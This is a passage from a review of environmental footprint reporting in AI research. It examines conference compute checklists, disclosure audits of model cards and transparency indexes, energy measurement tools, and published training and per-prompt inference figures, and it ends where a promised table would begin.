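These figures count mentions, most of which may have nothing to do with the footprint of the research. One paper that counted for both sustainability and ecological impact is about placing sensors to monitor forests, a way robots might help the environment. A paper that reported its electricity use in kilowatt-hours but used none of the listed terms could have counted as a "no". The survey therefore gives no percentage for energy or carbon reporting.

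The researchers also did not check the classification against papers labelled by hand. Instead, they gave 500 papers to four language models, and the share classified as having a sustainability motive ranged from 2% to 15% depending on the model. They also ran DeepSeek-V3 200 times on each of two papers, one purely technical and one about environmental monitoring, and got consistent answers. But both papers were easy to classify, and consistent answers can still be wrong.

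*The Sustainability Gap in Robotics* argues that a model's errors on individual papers matter little in such a large sample. This is true of random errors, which tend to cancel out, but adding more papers will not help if a model regularly overlooks a certain way of describing environmental impact. The finding that few robotics papers discuss the environment is believable because all four models found few mentions, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

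Unlike most of the papers it examines, the robotics survey estimates its own footprint, at 650 kWh and 390 kg CO2e for about 50,000 prompts. The researchers calculated these figures rather than measuring them, multiplying the number of prompts by 13 Wh and the resulting energy by 0.6 kg CO2e per kWh. They took both factors from another study, which also covers water, but the survey does not give a water figure.

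### What text searches miss and miscount

A keyword search can miss information that a reader would find. Hershcovich and colleagues' program found public model weights in just over 4% of papers in 2022, while their readers found them in 13% of the EMNLP 2021 sample. The samples differ, but the team attributes the gap mainly to borderline cases that a fixed search pattern can't classify. Searches also have trouble with numbers in tables and images, and with unusual wording.

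Words with several meanings cause the opposite error. In NLP, "emission" is a standard term for a probability in some older language models. "Energy" can be a mathematical function that a model minimises, "footprint" often refers to computer memory, and "environment" is the usual word for the simulated world in which a program learns. A search for "water" would find papers on watermarking unless it matched only whole words. NeurIPS papers also now contain a checklist with a question about computing resources, so a search for that phrase would find the question even in papers where the answer was no.

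Language models handle ambiguous words better than keyword searches do. Chen and colleagues could tell theirs to ignore hardware used in earlier work, which would be hard with keywords. They still had to exclude vague descriptions such as "80GB GPU" and names of cloud services. Papers that use a commercial model over the internet often have no GPUs to report, because the computing takes place in another company's data centre. A count of GPUs can't distinguish such a paper from one that needed hardly any computing.

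The audits also used different denominators. Hershcovich and colleagues counted only deep learning papers, while Chen and colleagues included every paper in the main programme, even those that may not have involved GPU experiments. Some of the 50% that named no GPU model therefore had nothing to disclose. Part of the increase since 2020 may also have come from the spread of GPU-based research rather than greater openness.

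### The NeurIPS and ACL checklists

NeurIPS and ACL both require authors to fill in a checklist. On the 2025 NeurIPS checklist, authors state whether the paper gives the processor type, memory and running time needed to reproduce each experiment. The guidelines also call for them to estimate total compute and disclose whether the project needed more compute than the reported experiments, for example because of failed runs.

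The ACL equivalent, question C1 of the Responsible NLP Checklist, covers the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model), the total computing budget (for example, in GPU-hours) and the infrastructure. NeurIPS asks for more detail on individual runs and unreported work, while ACL asks about model size. Neither question mentions energy, carbon or water.

A "yes" on either checklist is weak evidence that a paper reports a usable figure. Question C1 combines three items, so an author who gives the model's size and the type of GPU but no hours might still answer "yes". Chen and colleagues therefore used the answers from EMNLP 2025 only to find the right sections of papers, not as data. Full reports of GPU model and number became three times as common while these checklists were in use, but there was no comparison group to show how much the checklists contributed.

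### The CVPR Compute Reporting Form

The Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), the leading conference on computer vision, went a step further in 2026. Authors had to submit a separate form with the details themselves, and not just state that the paper contained them. The Compute Reporting Form has five sections to fill in:

| Section | Status | Fields |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hardware | Mandatory | Processor model and cores; GPU type, number and memory; system memory and storage; type of infrastructure; cloud provider and machine type |
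| 2. Task and computing | Optional | Task and dataset; scores of the new method and the strongest baseline; model size; training, inference and total computing |
| 3. Development | Optional | Total hours for the project, split into eight kinds of work; dates; software and number format |
| 4. Logs | Optional | Anonymised records from Weights & Biases, a service for tracking experiments |
| 5. Verification | Mandatory | Confirmation of accuracy, paper number, date and comments |

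Section 2 of CVPR's reporting form covers only the computing needed to reproduce the main result. Section 3 covers the whole project, with separate fields for fine-tuning, model compression, the search for good settings, and failed experiments. If enough authors completed Section 3, CVPR would have figures for experimentation and post-training adaptation, two stages that researchers who study AI's footprint rarely separate from training.

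But authors could leave all of this blank, and even the mandatory hardware section had an exception. Three weeks before the deadline, CVPR clarified that authors who could not or would not share data still had to submit the form, with an explanation in the comments. Acceptable reasons included lack of time, trade secrets and competition.

Reviewers and area chairs, who decide which papers to accept, do not see the forms. CVPR promises in its guidelines that a separate committee will handle the data and that the link between form and paper will be deleted six months after the conference. According to the clarification, however, only the programme chairs will see the data. This secrecy protects authors with few or very many GPUs from prejudice, but it also keeps the information from the paper's readers.

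One completed form is public in the supplementary material of a CVPR workshop paper. The authors entered one A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory on a shared university or research cluster. They did not know the system's total memory or type of storage, and they left every field for hours or number of calculations empty. At an assumed 300 watts, that GPU would have used about 7 kWh in a day or 216 kWh in a month, and readers cannot tell from the form which is closer. This single form doesn't show how most authors responded, but it met the requirements.

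CVPR offered awards as an incentive to complete the optional sections of its reporting form. The efficiency awards rely on the ratio of computing to improvement over the baseline. In the form's example, a method that took 1,000 hours and improved a score by 58.55% needed about 17 hours for each 1% of improvement. This ratio depends on the choice of score. Raising accuracy from 90% to 95% is a 5.6% improvement, but measured as a drop in the error rate from 10% to 5%, the same result is a 50% improvement, which makes the method look about nine times as efficient.

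The University of Surrey's *Surrey AI breakthrough wins top international award for computational efficiency and sustainability* (2026) describes one of these prizes, the first Compute Gold Star, as an honour for sustainability, but the award criteria include no environmental measure. Another Surrey team, from the research centre DECaDE (2026), won the transparency award, which requires logs.

### From hardware to environmental burdens

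CVPR lists "estimating environmental impact" among the uses of the data from its reporting form, but the form has no field for electricity, location, carbon or water. Emma Strubell was one of the committee's chairs, and Sasha Luccioni advised it. In 2022, Hershcovich and colleagues had proposed a five-item minimum report that included hardware power and location.

Energy is the easiest environmental burden to estimate from the form, provided that authors report their hours. But they enter GPU and processor hours as a single total, and an hour on a GPU can use many times as much electricity as an hour on one processor core. The optional logs are more promising because Weights & Biases can record a GPU's power draw during a run.

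Converting energy use to carbon emissions requires knowing where the electricity was used. The form records the cloud provider but not the region, and a large provider has data centres on many different grids. At 132 g CO2e per kWh, the factor in Thomassen's Spanish calculation, 100 kWh would cause about 13 kg of emissions. At 600 g, the factor used in the robotics survey, it would cause 60 kg. An average factor might give a reasonable total for the whole conference, but not for a single paper.

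Estimating water use requires even more information, because two identical GPUs running for the same number of hours can consume very different amounts of water, depending on the cooling system, the weather and the power stations. Researchers would need the name of the data centre or at least its region.

Knowing the GPU type helps estimate metal use and toxic releases, but calculating a paper's share also requires the hours of use. The method of Falk and colleagues spreads a card's burden over three years of use, so 1,000 hours on an A100 would account for 3.8% of the card's metals and toxic releases. The form would supply only the hours and the type of card, so the method works only for cards whose metals and toxicity have already been analysed.

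### The results and the future of the form

CVPR's *Main Conference Program* (2026) promised highlights at the conference in June and a full report afterwards. The potential dataset is valuable because it would cover both accepted papers and rejected ones, which audits of published papers can't include, out of 16,092 submissions.

Public information about the results is scarce. The closing press release from CVPR (2026) does not mention them. According to an attendee's blog post, *61. CVPR 2026 Recap* (mlhonk, 2026), the main finding was that papers with more GPUs were much more likely to be accepted. The post contains no figures, so readers cannot judge how strong the link is or how many authors supplied data. It suggests that more GPUs allow more experiments and therefore more chances of success, but well-equipped laboratories may also have more experienced researchers. The finding is about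 access to hardware, not environmental impact.

According to a notice on the CVPR website, dated 28 October without a year, the programme committee "releases compute report". The notice probably announces the reporting form rather than the promised report, because it was already online in April 2026, two months before the conference, and so most likely dates from 2025.

CVPR may have dropped its compute form requirement. The summary of new and continuing rules at the start of its 2027 guidelines does not mention the form, and the summary of grounds for rejection without review does not include a missing one. The new compulsory disclosure is a statement on the use of language models, and papers without it face rejection without review. The organisers called the 2026 compute form a pilot and could still bring it back.

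## Audits of model cards and company documentation

Developers describe many AI models in a technical report, a product announcement or a model card (a short document published alongside the model), and never in a conference paper. Three recent audits of this material each found that most developers publish no environmental figures. Only one audit team looked for figures on water, and none looked for figures on metals or toxicity.

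### Notable models

In *Misinformation by Omission*, Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025) sorted 754 models released between 2010 and the first quarter of 2025. They took the models from the research group Epoch AI's list, which includes state-of-the-art, highly cited and historically important models.

A model counted as "direct disclosure" if its developer had published a measured or estimated figure for its energy use or greenhouse gas emissions. It counted as "indirect disclosure" if the developer had published the amount of training compute or released the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), because outsiders could use these to estimate some of its environmental impact. The rest counted as "no disclosure".

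No developer on the list published a direct environmental figure before 2019, and only 17% of the models from 2010 to 2018 had indirect disclosure. Direct disclosure peaked at 10% of the models released in 2022. By the first quarter of 2025, most new models again had no disclosure.

Luccioni and colleagues link this reversal to the commercial models that followed ChatGPT. Part of the reversal may be due to companies that have always been secretive releasing a growing share of notable models. That would lower the disclosure rate even if no developer changed its practice.

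The indirect category is also lenient. A researcher who has a model's weights can run it and measure the energy it uses to answer requests, but can't tell from the weights how long training took or where it happened.

### Disclosure weighted by use

A count of models gives an obscure research model the same weight as one that handles millions of requests. To see which models people were using, Luccioni and colleagues looked at data from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models through one interface and publishes the number of tokens each model processes.

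Of the 20 most used models in May 2025, only Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had direct environmental disclosure. Two DeepSeek models and one Mistral model had indirect disclosure. Measured in tokens, 84% of use went to models with no disclosure, 14% to models with indirect disclosure and 2% to the Llama model.

Most of the difference from the first audit comes from looking only at popular models. By simple count, 80% of the 20 models had no disclosure, 15% had indirect disclosure and 5% had direct disclosure, which is close to the token shares. Weighting by tokens mainly lowers the figure for direct disclosure, because the one model in that category had little traffic.

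OpenRouter handles only part of the world's AI use. Its data exclude conversations in the ChatGPT and Gemini apps, and traffic from businesses that buy access directly from a developer. Including these would probably raise the 84% figure, since the most popular apps run on closed models. The data also exclude people who run open models on their own machines, and including them would lower the figure. The data cover a single month, and a model's share of tokens can differ from its share of energy use, because large models use more energy per token than small ones.

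Even the 2% is less informative than it looks, because Meta's published emissions for its Llama models cover training, not the impact of a user's request.

When companies publish no energy data, weak estimates can spread. Luccioni and colleagues read 100 news articles on ChatGPT's energy use and found that 53 repeated either a figure of 3 watt-hours per request or the related claim that a request uses ten times as much energy as a Google search. They found that the 3 watt-hour figure combined a 2023 remark by the chairman of Google's parent company, who had no connection to OpenAI, with Google's 2009 figure for the energy used by a search. Only five of the articles called for transparency or caution about such numbers.

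### Emissions fields on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing open AI models, has had an optional data field for training emissions on its model pages since 2022. *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) found this field in 2,422 of 2,099,013 repositories, the folders that hold a model and its documentation. Another 126 mentioned energy use or emissions in their description files, bringing the total to about 0.12% of repositories.

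This percentage understates how common disclosure is, because many repositories contain copies or compressed versions of existing models that involved no new training. Wang and colleagues therefore examined models with more than 5,000 downloads. Of the 5,227 that remained after they removed duplicates, 338 (6.5%) had emissions disclosures, about 50 times the rate for the whole platform.

Some of the disclosed figures were clearly wrong. NVIDIA reported 5,380 tonnes for a model with 7 billion parameters, nearly ten times the estimate for the much larger GPT-3. That figure no longer appears on the model's page. The page for a text moderation model gave 0.04 grams, about as much as a single GPU accounts for in one second of computing. Wang and colleagues discarded 46 of the 338 figures as unreliable or implausible, leaving 292.

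The GPU type was available for 18% of the popular models, the number of chips for 8%, the training time for 3% and the region for 1%. Only 15 models (0.3%) had a figure for electricity use. Emissions figures were about 20 times as common as energy figures, probably because Hugging Face provides a standard field for emissions. Research papers, by contrast, report energy more often than emissions. Without the electricity figure, readers can't check the emissions calculation or redo it for another grid.

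### How *Hugging Carbon* fills the gaps

Wang and colleagues wanted to estimate the training emissions of all 5,227 models, so they had to supply a great deal of missing information. They sorted the repositories into three tiers:

| Tier | Available information | Method | Repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hardware and running time, or total calculations | Energy from running time and power, multiplied by carbon intensity | 742 |
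| 2 | Total calculations, but no hardware or running time | Typical hardware and a formula fitted to other models | 2,623 |
| 3 | Number of parameters at most | A formula based on model size, or the average for similar models | 3,273 |

These counts include duplicates that were later removed. Almost half of the repositories are in Tier 3, where the estimate depends on little more than the model's size.

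The formulas are statistical fits. In Tier 2, ten times as many calculations means about seven times the emissions. Emissions rise about 28-fold for a tenfold increase in parameters in Tier 3, presumably because developers also train larger models on more data. If a model's page did not say where it was trained, the team inferred the region from the developer's computing facilities or affiliation, or used a global average of 445 g CO2 per kWh. They assumed a PUE of 1.2 throughout.

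The total came to about 60,000 tonnes of CO2e, plus or minus 24,000. This figure covers only the training of the released versions and leaves out abandoned experiments, use of the models and hardware manufacture.

Wang and colleagues checked their estimates against the 292 disclosed figures. Of the estimates, 74% were within a factor of two and 82% within a factor of three. They estimated 25 tonnes for BLOOM, compared with 24.7 disclosed, and 1,010 tonnes for Meta's Llama 3 70B, compared with 1,900 disclosed.

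They calculated these results after dropping the models with the smallest and largest errors. The paper describes this both as keeping the central 95% and as cutting 5% from each end, which would keep 90%. Either way, dropping these models makes little difference to the 74%. Even if they cut 5% from each end and all the largest errors were misses, the share for all 292 models would be about 72%. Counting the 46 discarded figures as misses too would reduce it to about 62%. Discarding those figures was reasonable, since many were probably developers' mistakes, but it also removed some of the worst disagreements.

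A more basic problem is that the disclosed figures may not be measurements. Developers often calculate them with the same kind of formula that Wang and colleagues use in Tier 1, so a close match may only show that two similar calculations agree.

The check also provides little evidence about Tier 3, because developers who disclose emissions tend to document their models better in other ways. To test the lower tiers, Wang and colleagues treated known details as missing and estimated again. In Tier 3, 90% of the results stayed within about a factor of two. This supports using the method for a rough total, but an estimate for any one poorly documented model could be far off.

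### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on what they disclose about their main AI model. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Three of these are environmental and cover the energy and water used to build the model and the resulting carbon emissions.

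Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the three: AI21 Labs, Alibaba, Amazon, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, received all three points. Meta disclosed only emissions, reporting 1,999 tonnes for training Llama 4 by the location-based method and zero by the market-based method.

As many companies therefore reported water use as energy use (two each), although research papers report water much less often. One reason may be that the Index includes a specific request for water figures. Seven companies, including IBM, Writer and Meta, filled in a report for the Index, while the researchers gathered the information on the other six themselves. But a direct request was often not enough, since AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google and OpenAI also filled in reports and gave no environmental figures.

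Under the scoring rules in the *Google Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), a company can earn a point with an estimate rounded to one significant figure, as long as it describes its method. It can even earn the point without a number if it explains what information it lacks from another party, such as a cloud provider, and why.

The rules include sample answers for the three indicators, all based on the same training compute of 5 × 10²⁵ calculations. Dividing this by an assumed efficiency for A100 GPUs gives about 13,000 MWh, which the sample rounds to 10,000. Multiplying the energy use by US averages gives 5,000 tonnes of CO2 and 20 million litres of water. A company could therefore earn all three points by applying three conversion factors to its training compute.

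The estimate depends heavily on the factors chosen. With the speed and power that Wang and colleagues assume for an A100, the same training would use about 51,000 MWh excluding cooling, nearly four times as much, but either estimate would earn the point.

The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but 55 of the indicators were new and others had become stricter, so the drop is not a clean measure of declining openness. The decline is clearer at AI21 Labs, which disclosed its training compute, emissions and energy use (which it put at 570,000 to 760,000 kWh) in 2024 but none of these in 2025.

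The project website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), presents the December 2025 edition as the latest, and there is no sign of a 2026 edition. A journal published the paper on the December 2025 edition in 2026, so Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) refers to that edition. It scored the companies' flagship models as of May 2025, which newer models have since replaced.

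### Why Google and Mistral scored zero

Google and Mistral published studies of their AI's footprint in 2025, but neither company received an environmental point from the Index. Google's August study estimates the impact of a single prompt. Axios' *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts* (2025) reported that Google does not apply the method to training, and the Index's scorers cited this omission as the reason for the zeros. Wan and colleagues add that a figure per prompt can't show the total impact of using a model unless the company also says how many prompts it handles.

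In its response to the Index, Google wrote that it was not yet technically feasible to measure training energy precisely and consistently across different AI systems, and that there was no standard method. This is a reasonable objection to ranking companies, but the Index does not require precision. According to Luccioni and colleagues, Google has also previously reported emissions of about 1,248 tonnes of CO2e for training its open Gemma models.

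For water, Google gave the total for its data centres and offices, about 24 billion litres in 2023. The scorers did not accept this figure because it does not show how much water was used to build Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* links to Mistral's footprint study but records "No information provided" for energy, without explaining why. The study probably did not fit the indicators. The Index scored Mistral Medium 3, while the study covers an older model, Mistral Large 2. According to a summary by the software developer Simon Willison, the study's main figures also combine training with 18 months of use, so they do not give the impact of building the model alone.

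### Burdens the audits did not cover

Mistral's study includes a figure for abiotic depletion, which very few AI developers have published. None of these audits checked for that metric, so they would not have credited the figure even if it had been for a model they covered.

| Audit | Sample | Burdens covered | Anything beyond energy and carbon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luccioni and colleagues, notable models | 754 models | Energy, greenhouse gases | No |
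| Luccioni and colleagues, OpenRouter | 20 most used models | Energy, greenhouse gases | No |
| Wang and colleagues | 2.1 million repositories, 5,227 models in detail | Energy, greenhouse gases | No |
| Wan and colleagues | 13 flagship models | Energy, greenhouse gases, water | Water only |

The audits also concentrate on training. In its response to the carbon indicator, Google mentions its life cycle assessment of chip manufacturing and predicts that manufacturing's share of emissions will grow as Google's electricity becomes cleaner. The Index has no indicator for chip manufacturing or equipment disposal.

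In these audits, a company that published figures for metals, toxic releases or electronic waste would therefore look no more open than one that published nothing. Few companies disclose even their energy use, so such figures are probably rare, but the audits do not count them.

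## Measurements of energy and carbon in training and inference

Few published figures for energy and carbon come directly from a meter, even though these are the environmental impacts that papers cover best. Some researchers record the electricity a machine draws from the wall, and others read sensors on its chips. Many multiply the running time by the power rating in the hardware's data sheet. These methods can give results that differ by a factor of four for the same model.

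### Meters, sensors and estimates

The most direct way to measure a machine's energy use is to put a meter between the machine and its electricity supply. *Calculating Software's Energy Use and Carbon Emissions* (Pathania, Bamby and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 21 tools, describes such meters as highly accurate but hard to install across many servers. A wall meter records the energy used by the whole machine, including fans and losses in the power supply, but it can't separate one program's use from another's. Researchers therefore have to isolate the run they want to measure. In *MLPerf Power* (2024), a benchmark for the energy efficiency of machine learning systems, small devices send an electrical signal at the start and end of each run, so that only the readings in between count.

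To measure energy use, most AI researchers rely on sensors in the chips. The NVIDIA Management Library (NVML) gives the power draw of a GPU, and Intel's Running Average Power Limit (RAPL) gives the energy use of a processor and, on some machines, its memory. *Optimising for Energy Efficiency and Performance in Machine Learning* (Dos Santos Ferreira, Paleyes and Lawrence, 2026) cites an error of ±5% for NVIDIA's readings. RAPL covers the whole processor, including any other programs running on it, so *Joule-Profiler* (2026), a tool for measuring the energy use of software builds, treats RAPL readings as an upper limit for the program under test. Since 2020, reading RAPL on Linux has usually required administrator rights because of a security flaw, and most cloud customers have no access to it.

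Trackers such as CodeCarbon and Carbontracker collect these readings during a run and convert them to carbon emissions. Carbontracker also forecasts the total for a training run, so a user can stop a run that would use too much energy. Trackers use assumed values where data are missing. According to Pathania and colleagues, CodeCarbon assumes that memory draws 3 watts per 8 GB, and if it has no carbon intensity for the location, it can use a global average of 475 g CO2e per kWh.

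Trackers can also contain mistakes. *ML-EcoLyzer* (Miñoza, Laylo and colleagues, 2026) presents a tracker whose printed formula divides watt-seconds by 3,600 and labels the result kilowatt-hours, though it is in watt-hours. The paper's averages for families of text models range from 15 to 121 grams of CO2 per inference, or 500 to 4,000 times the 0.03 grams that Google reports for a prompt to its Gemini assistant. If the software contains the same error, these averages are 1,000 times too high.

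Researchers without access to sensors often estimate energy use by multiplying running time by a chip's thermal design power (TDP), the heat it gives off under a steady heavy load. Chips rarely work that hard all the time. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with sensor readings for 40 types of model and found that it nearly always overestimated energy use. In the worst case, a small coding model on an H100, the estimate was 4.1 times the measured energy.

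Counting calculations is the least direct way to estimate energy use. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* that fetching data from main memory takes about 6,000 times as much energy as a single 16-bit calculation. Two programs with the same number of calculations can therefore use very different amounts of energy. At Google, machine learning accounted for 70% to 80% of calculations but no more than 15% of energy use.

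### A test of CodeCarbon

*Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption* (Fischer, 2025) checked CodeCarbon's energy estimates against a plug-in energy meter. In this inexpensive setup, a camera photographed the meter's display at the start and end of each run, and software read the digits. A workstation with one RTX 4090 GPU ran 30 image classifiers for two minutes each and 20 language models for 15 minutes each. Fischer averaged three runs of each experiment.

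The energy tracker CodeCarbon consistently reported 20% to 30% less energy than was actually used, mainly because it leaves out components without sensors, such as the power supply.

Fischer also tested the method used by the online calculator ML CO2 Impact, which assumes constant power. Its estimates ranged from 40% too low to 40% too high. It overestimated the energy use of small models, which don't fully use a GPU, and underestimated that of large ones.

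The underestimates are compatible with the finding that rated power gives too high a figure, because the two studies made different comparisons. Chung and colleagues compared a GPU's rated power with the power the GPU drew, while Fischer compared a GPU's rated power with the power drawn by the whole workstation, which reached 534 watts. The calculator's value of 300 watts for the RTX 4090 is also well below NVIDIA's rating of 450 watts.

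Errors were much larger when the models ran on the CPU instead of the GPU. For one image classifier, CodeCarbon missed 5,225 watt-seconds per 1,000 images on the CPU, compared with 12 on the GPU. Part of this increase must come from running time, since a CPU takes far longer to classify the same images.

The test covered only one machine and no training, so the 20% to 30% error can't be used to correct every CodeCarbon figure. A server with eight GPUs, for example, has a different mix of parts. Dos Santos Ferreira and colleagues chose CodeCarbon because an earlier comparison had found it the closest of several tools to wall meters, but the closest tool could still be 25% too low. The error matters little when comparing two models on one computer but becomes important when adding up the energy use of a whole project.

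### The BLOOM training run

*Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023) is the best-known breakdown of training emissions. BLOOM's final training run took 118 days on an average of 384 A100 GPUs at Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer.

| Share | Basis | Energy | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic | GPU-hours × rated power of 400 watts | 433,196 kWh | 24.7 t (49%) |
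| Idle | Metered power without any training under way | 256,646 kWh | 14.6 t (29%) |
| Embodied | Published figures for similar servers and GPUs | Not applicable | 11.2 t (22%) |
| Total | | 689,842 kWh | 50.5 t |

"Idle" here means the power needed to keep the system ready, which the training run also required. The researchers first metered the cluster with the servers off and only the network, storage and cooling running, which took 27 kW. Switching the servers on without giving them any work added 64 kW, and training added another 109 kW, for a total of 200 kW. Counting only the dynamic share, the 109 kW added by training, would therefore have left out almost half of the power.

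Luccioni and colleagues based the idle share on metered power. They could not track power throughout the run, so they calculated the dynamic share from the GPUs' rated power, on the grounds that the GPUs were almost fully busy. This probably counts some electricity twice, because the 400-watt rating covers everything a GPU draws, including its idle power, and the researchers then added the idle power of the whole cluster. Multiplying the metered 200 kW by the length of the run gives about 568,000 kWh and 32 tonnes of CO2e, compared with 690,000 kWh and 39 tonnes in the study. With embodied emissions, the total would be about 44 tonnes instead of 50.5, still excluding the project's many trial runs.

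Newer disclosures do not necessarily use better measurements. Thomassen's 2026 appendix on the Barcelona runs also estimates energy by multiplying GPU-hours by an assumed power draw. Meta's 2025 location-based emissions figure for Llama 4 is about 80 times BLOOM's emissions from dynamic power use.

### Estimates by outsiders

When developers publish no measurements, outsiders have to guess what hardware was used, how long it ran and which electricity grid supplied it. Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, warned in 2022 that such estimates had been off by a factor of 100 to 100,000, with both ends of the range based on a single figure.

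In 2019, Strubell and colleagues estimated the emissions from the neural architecture search that Google had used to find a language model called the Evolved Transformer. In such a search, a program trains many candidate designs to find a good one. The estimate was 284 tonnes of CO2e, 88 times the 3.2 tonnes in Google's internal records. A factor of about five came from assuming an older GPU and an average data centre. The remaining factor of nearly 19 came from assuming that Google had tested every design on the full task, when it had used a much smaller one.

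The factor of 100,000 arose because several later papers misread the 284 tonnes as the emissions from training the finished model once. Patterson and colleagues put those emissions at 2.4 kg, about 120,000 times less. An earlier paper, *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021), gave two figures for that training run, which used 30 kWh in Iowa. It emitted 14.3 kg at the local grid's carbon intensity, or 2.4 kg after subtracting Google's purchases of clean energy. With the first figure, the error is a factor of about 20,000.

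The case shows how wrong an outsider's estimate can be when they don't know what a company ran, but an error that large is not typical. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* assumed the wrong location and electricity mix for BLOOM and estimated 220 tonnes, compared with published figures of 50 to 80 tonnes. This was one of the largest discrepancies in its checks. Its estimate of 15,000 tonnes for GPT-4 is close to a reference value of 12,000 to 15,000 tonnes, but OpenAI has never published a figure, so the reference value is also an estimate. Most of the *Hugging Carbon* estimates were within a factor of two of developers' own figures.

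### Google's energy use per prompt

For inference, the most detailed figures from a live service are by Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*. They metered the power supplies of the machines that serve Google's Gemini assistant, added up the energy for each model and divided it by the number of prompts. In May 2025, the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh). The total depends on what the count includes:

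| What the count includes | Added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in the most efficient tenth of data centres | 0.10 Wh | 0.10 Wh |
| AI chips in all data centres | 0.04 Wh | 0.14 Wh |
| Processors and memory of the host machines | 0.06 Wh | 0.20 Wh |
| Idle machines | 0.02 Wh | 0.22 Wh |
| Cooling and power conversion | 0.02 Wh | 0.24 Wh |

The first row approximates a laboratory benchmark, which measures only the AI chips while they are in constant use. The real service used 2.4 times as much electricity. Google keeps spare machines running to handle traffic surges and breakdowns, and their electricity counts as part of the service's use. The full count still excludes training, data storage, the internet connection and the user's device.

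To find the median energy per prompt, 0.24 Wh, Elsworth and colleagues calculated each model's average energy per prompt, ranked the models by that average, and took the average of the model that served the middle prompt. They did not rank individual prompts, so long or difficult prompts to that model affect the result only through its average, and prompts to models that use more energy hardly affect it. The mean for all prompts is probably higher, because a small share of prompts used a disproportionate amount of energy. Multiplying 0.24 Wh by the number of prompts would therefore probably understate Google's total.

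Using the median also affects the trend. Google reports that energy use per median prompt fell by a factor of 33 in a year, which implies almost 8 Wh in May 2024. It attributes a factor of 23 to improvements in its models. If most users moved to a smaller model during the year, the median would have dropped sharply even if no model had become more efficient.

Other companies have published less. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT prompt uses 0.34 Wh, but he did not explain what the figure covered. Mistral reported emissions of 1.14 grams of CO2e for a 400-token response.

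These figures are far below the result for BLOOM, whose developers used CodeCarbon to track a public test service for 18 days in 2022. The service used 914 kWh for 230,768 requests, or about 4 Wh each. About three quarters of this energy was used to keep the model loaded in memory, because the service handled only 558 requests an hour, one at a time. CodeCarbon attributed 23% of the total to memory chips, a figure it probably assumed from their capacity.

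### Benchmarks, reasoning models and agents

Benchmarks let researchers compare many models on the same hardware, but they have to reproduce how a busy service works. A server normally processes many requests in a batch, so the requests share the energy it uses. The AI Energy Score, a public leaderboard, tests models with one request at a time, while the ML.ENERGY benchmark uses large batches. According to Elsworth and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B uses about 1.7 Wh per prompt on the AI Energy Score and 0.28 Wh on ML.ENERGY, a sixfold difference.

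The ML.ENERGY benchmark comes from a team at the University of Michigan. It sends a server a long queue of requests and counts only the period when the batch is full, leaving out the start and end of the test. For language models, it then calculates:

energy per response = (energy in the full period ÷ tokens generated in that period) × average tokens per response

The team's newer study, *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026), covers 46 models, including reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. On NVIDIA's B200 GPUs, solving problems with reasoning used an average of 4,625 joules (1.28 Wh) per response, about 25 times the 184 joules (0.05 Wh) used for ordinary chat.

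Qwen 3 32B, which can run with or without reasoning, used an average of 2,192 joules per response for problem solving with reasoning and 95 joules for chat without it. The problem-solving responses were about 11 times as long, averaging 7,035 tokens instead of 627. Each token also took about twice as much energy, 0.312 joules instead of 0.151, because long responses take up more GPU memory and the server could handle only 128 requests at once instead of 512. Since the tasks also differed, these figures don't show how much more energy the same question would take with reasoning switched on.

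These figures are low because they cover only the GPUs and come from the most efficient settings for each model. Multiplying by Google's ratio of total energy to chip energy, about 1.7, would raise the average for reasoning from 1.28 to 2.2 Wh, but this adjustment is rough because Google mainly uses its own chips. A server with small batches can use three to five times as much energy per token as one with large batches. Video uses far more energy than text, at 7 to 322 Wh per clip depending on the model, resolution and length.

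Energy measurements also become outdated quickly as hardware improves. At matched response speeds, the B200 GPU used less energy than the older H100 in 63 of 72 language-model comparisons, with a median saving of 35%.

Agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, are harder to compare because one task can involve many requests to a model. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) measures software development agents and counts the energy for loading the model, generating text and coordinating the agents, which is a more useful boundary than a single prompt. But the study uses CodeCarbon in a mode that estimates the power used by one program rather than the whole machine, so its totals leave out even more energy than Fischer's test would suggest.

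### From energy to carbon

Carbon figures are usually calculated by multiplying measured energy by a conversion factor. Experiments run in one place usually share the same factor, so ranking them by carbon gives the same order as ranking them by energy. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* leaves out CO2, although CodeCarbon calculates it automatically, because the figure "adds no information beyond the energy measurements".

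The carbon intensity is usually an average for a whole country and year. *Green500* (2026), which estimates the footprint of the Kuma computing cluster, uses such an average and acknowledges that it smooths out differences between hours and seasons. A job that ran on windy nights gets the same factor as one that ran during the evening peak. Carbon figures would add information if researchers combined hourly energy readings with hourly grid data. Google's 2021 calculation came closer to this, because it subtracted only clean energy the company had bought on the same grid for the same hour. The subtraction lowered the calculated carbon intensity of its Iowa data centre from 478 to 80 g per kWh.

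Google's median prompt shows how much the choice of factor matters. The energy is 0.24 Wh in every row of this table, and the last column adds 0.010 g, mainly for making the hardware:

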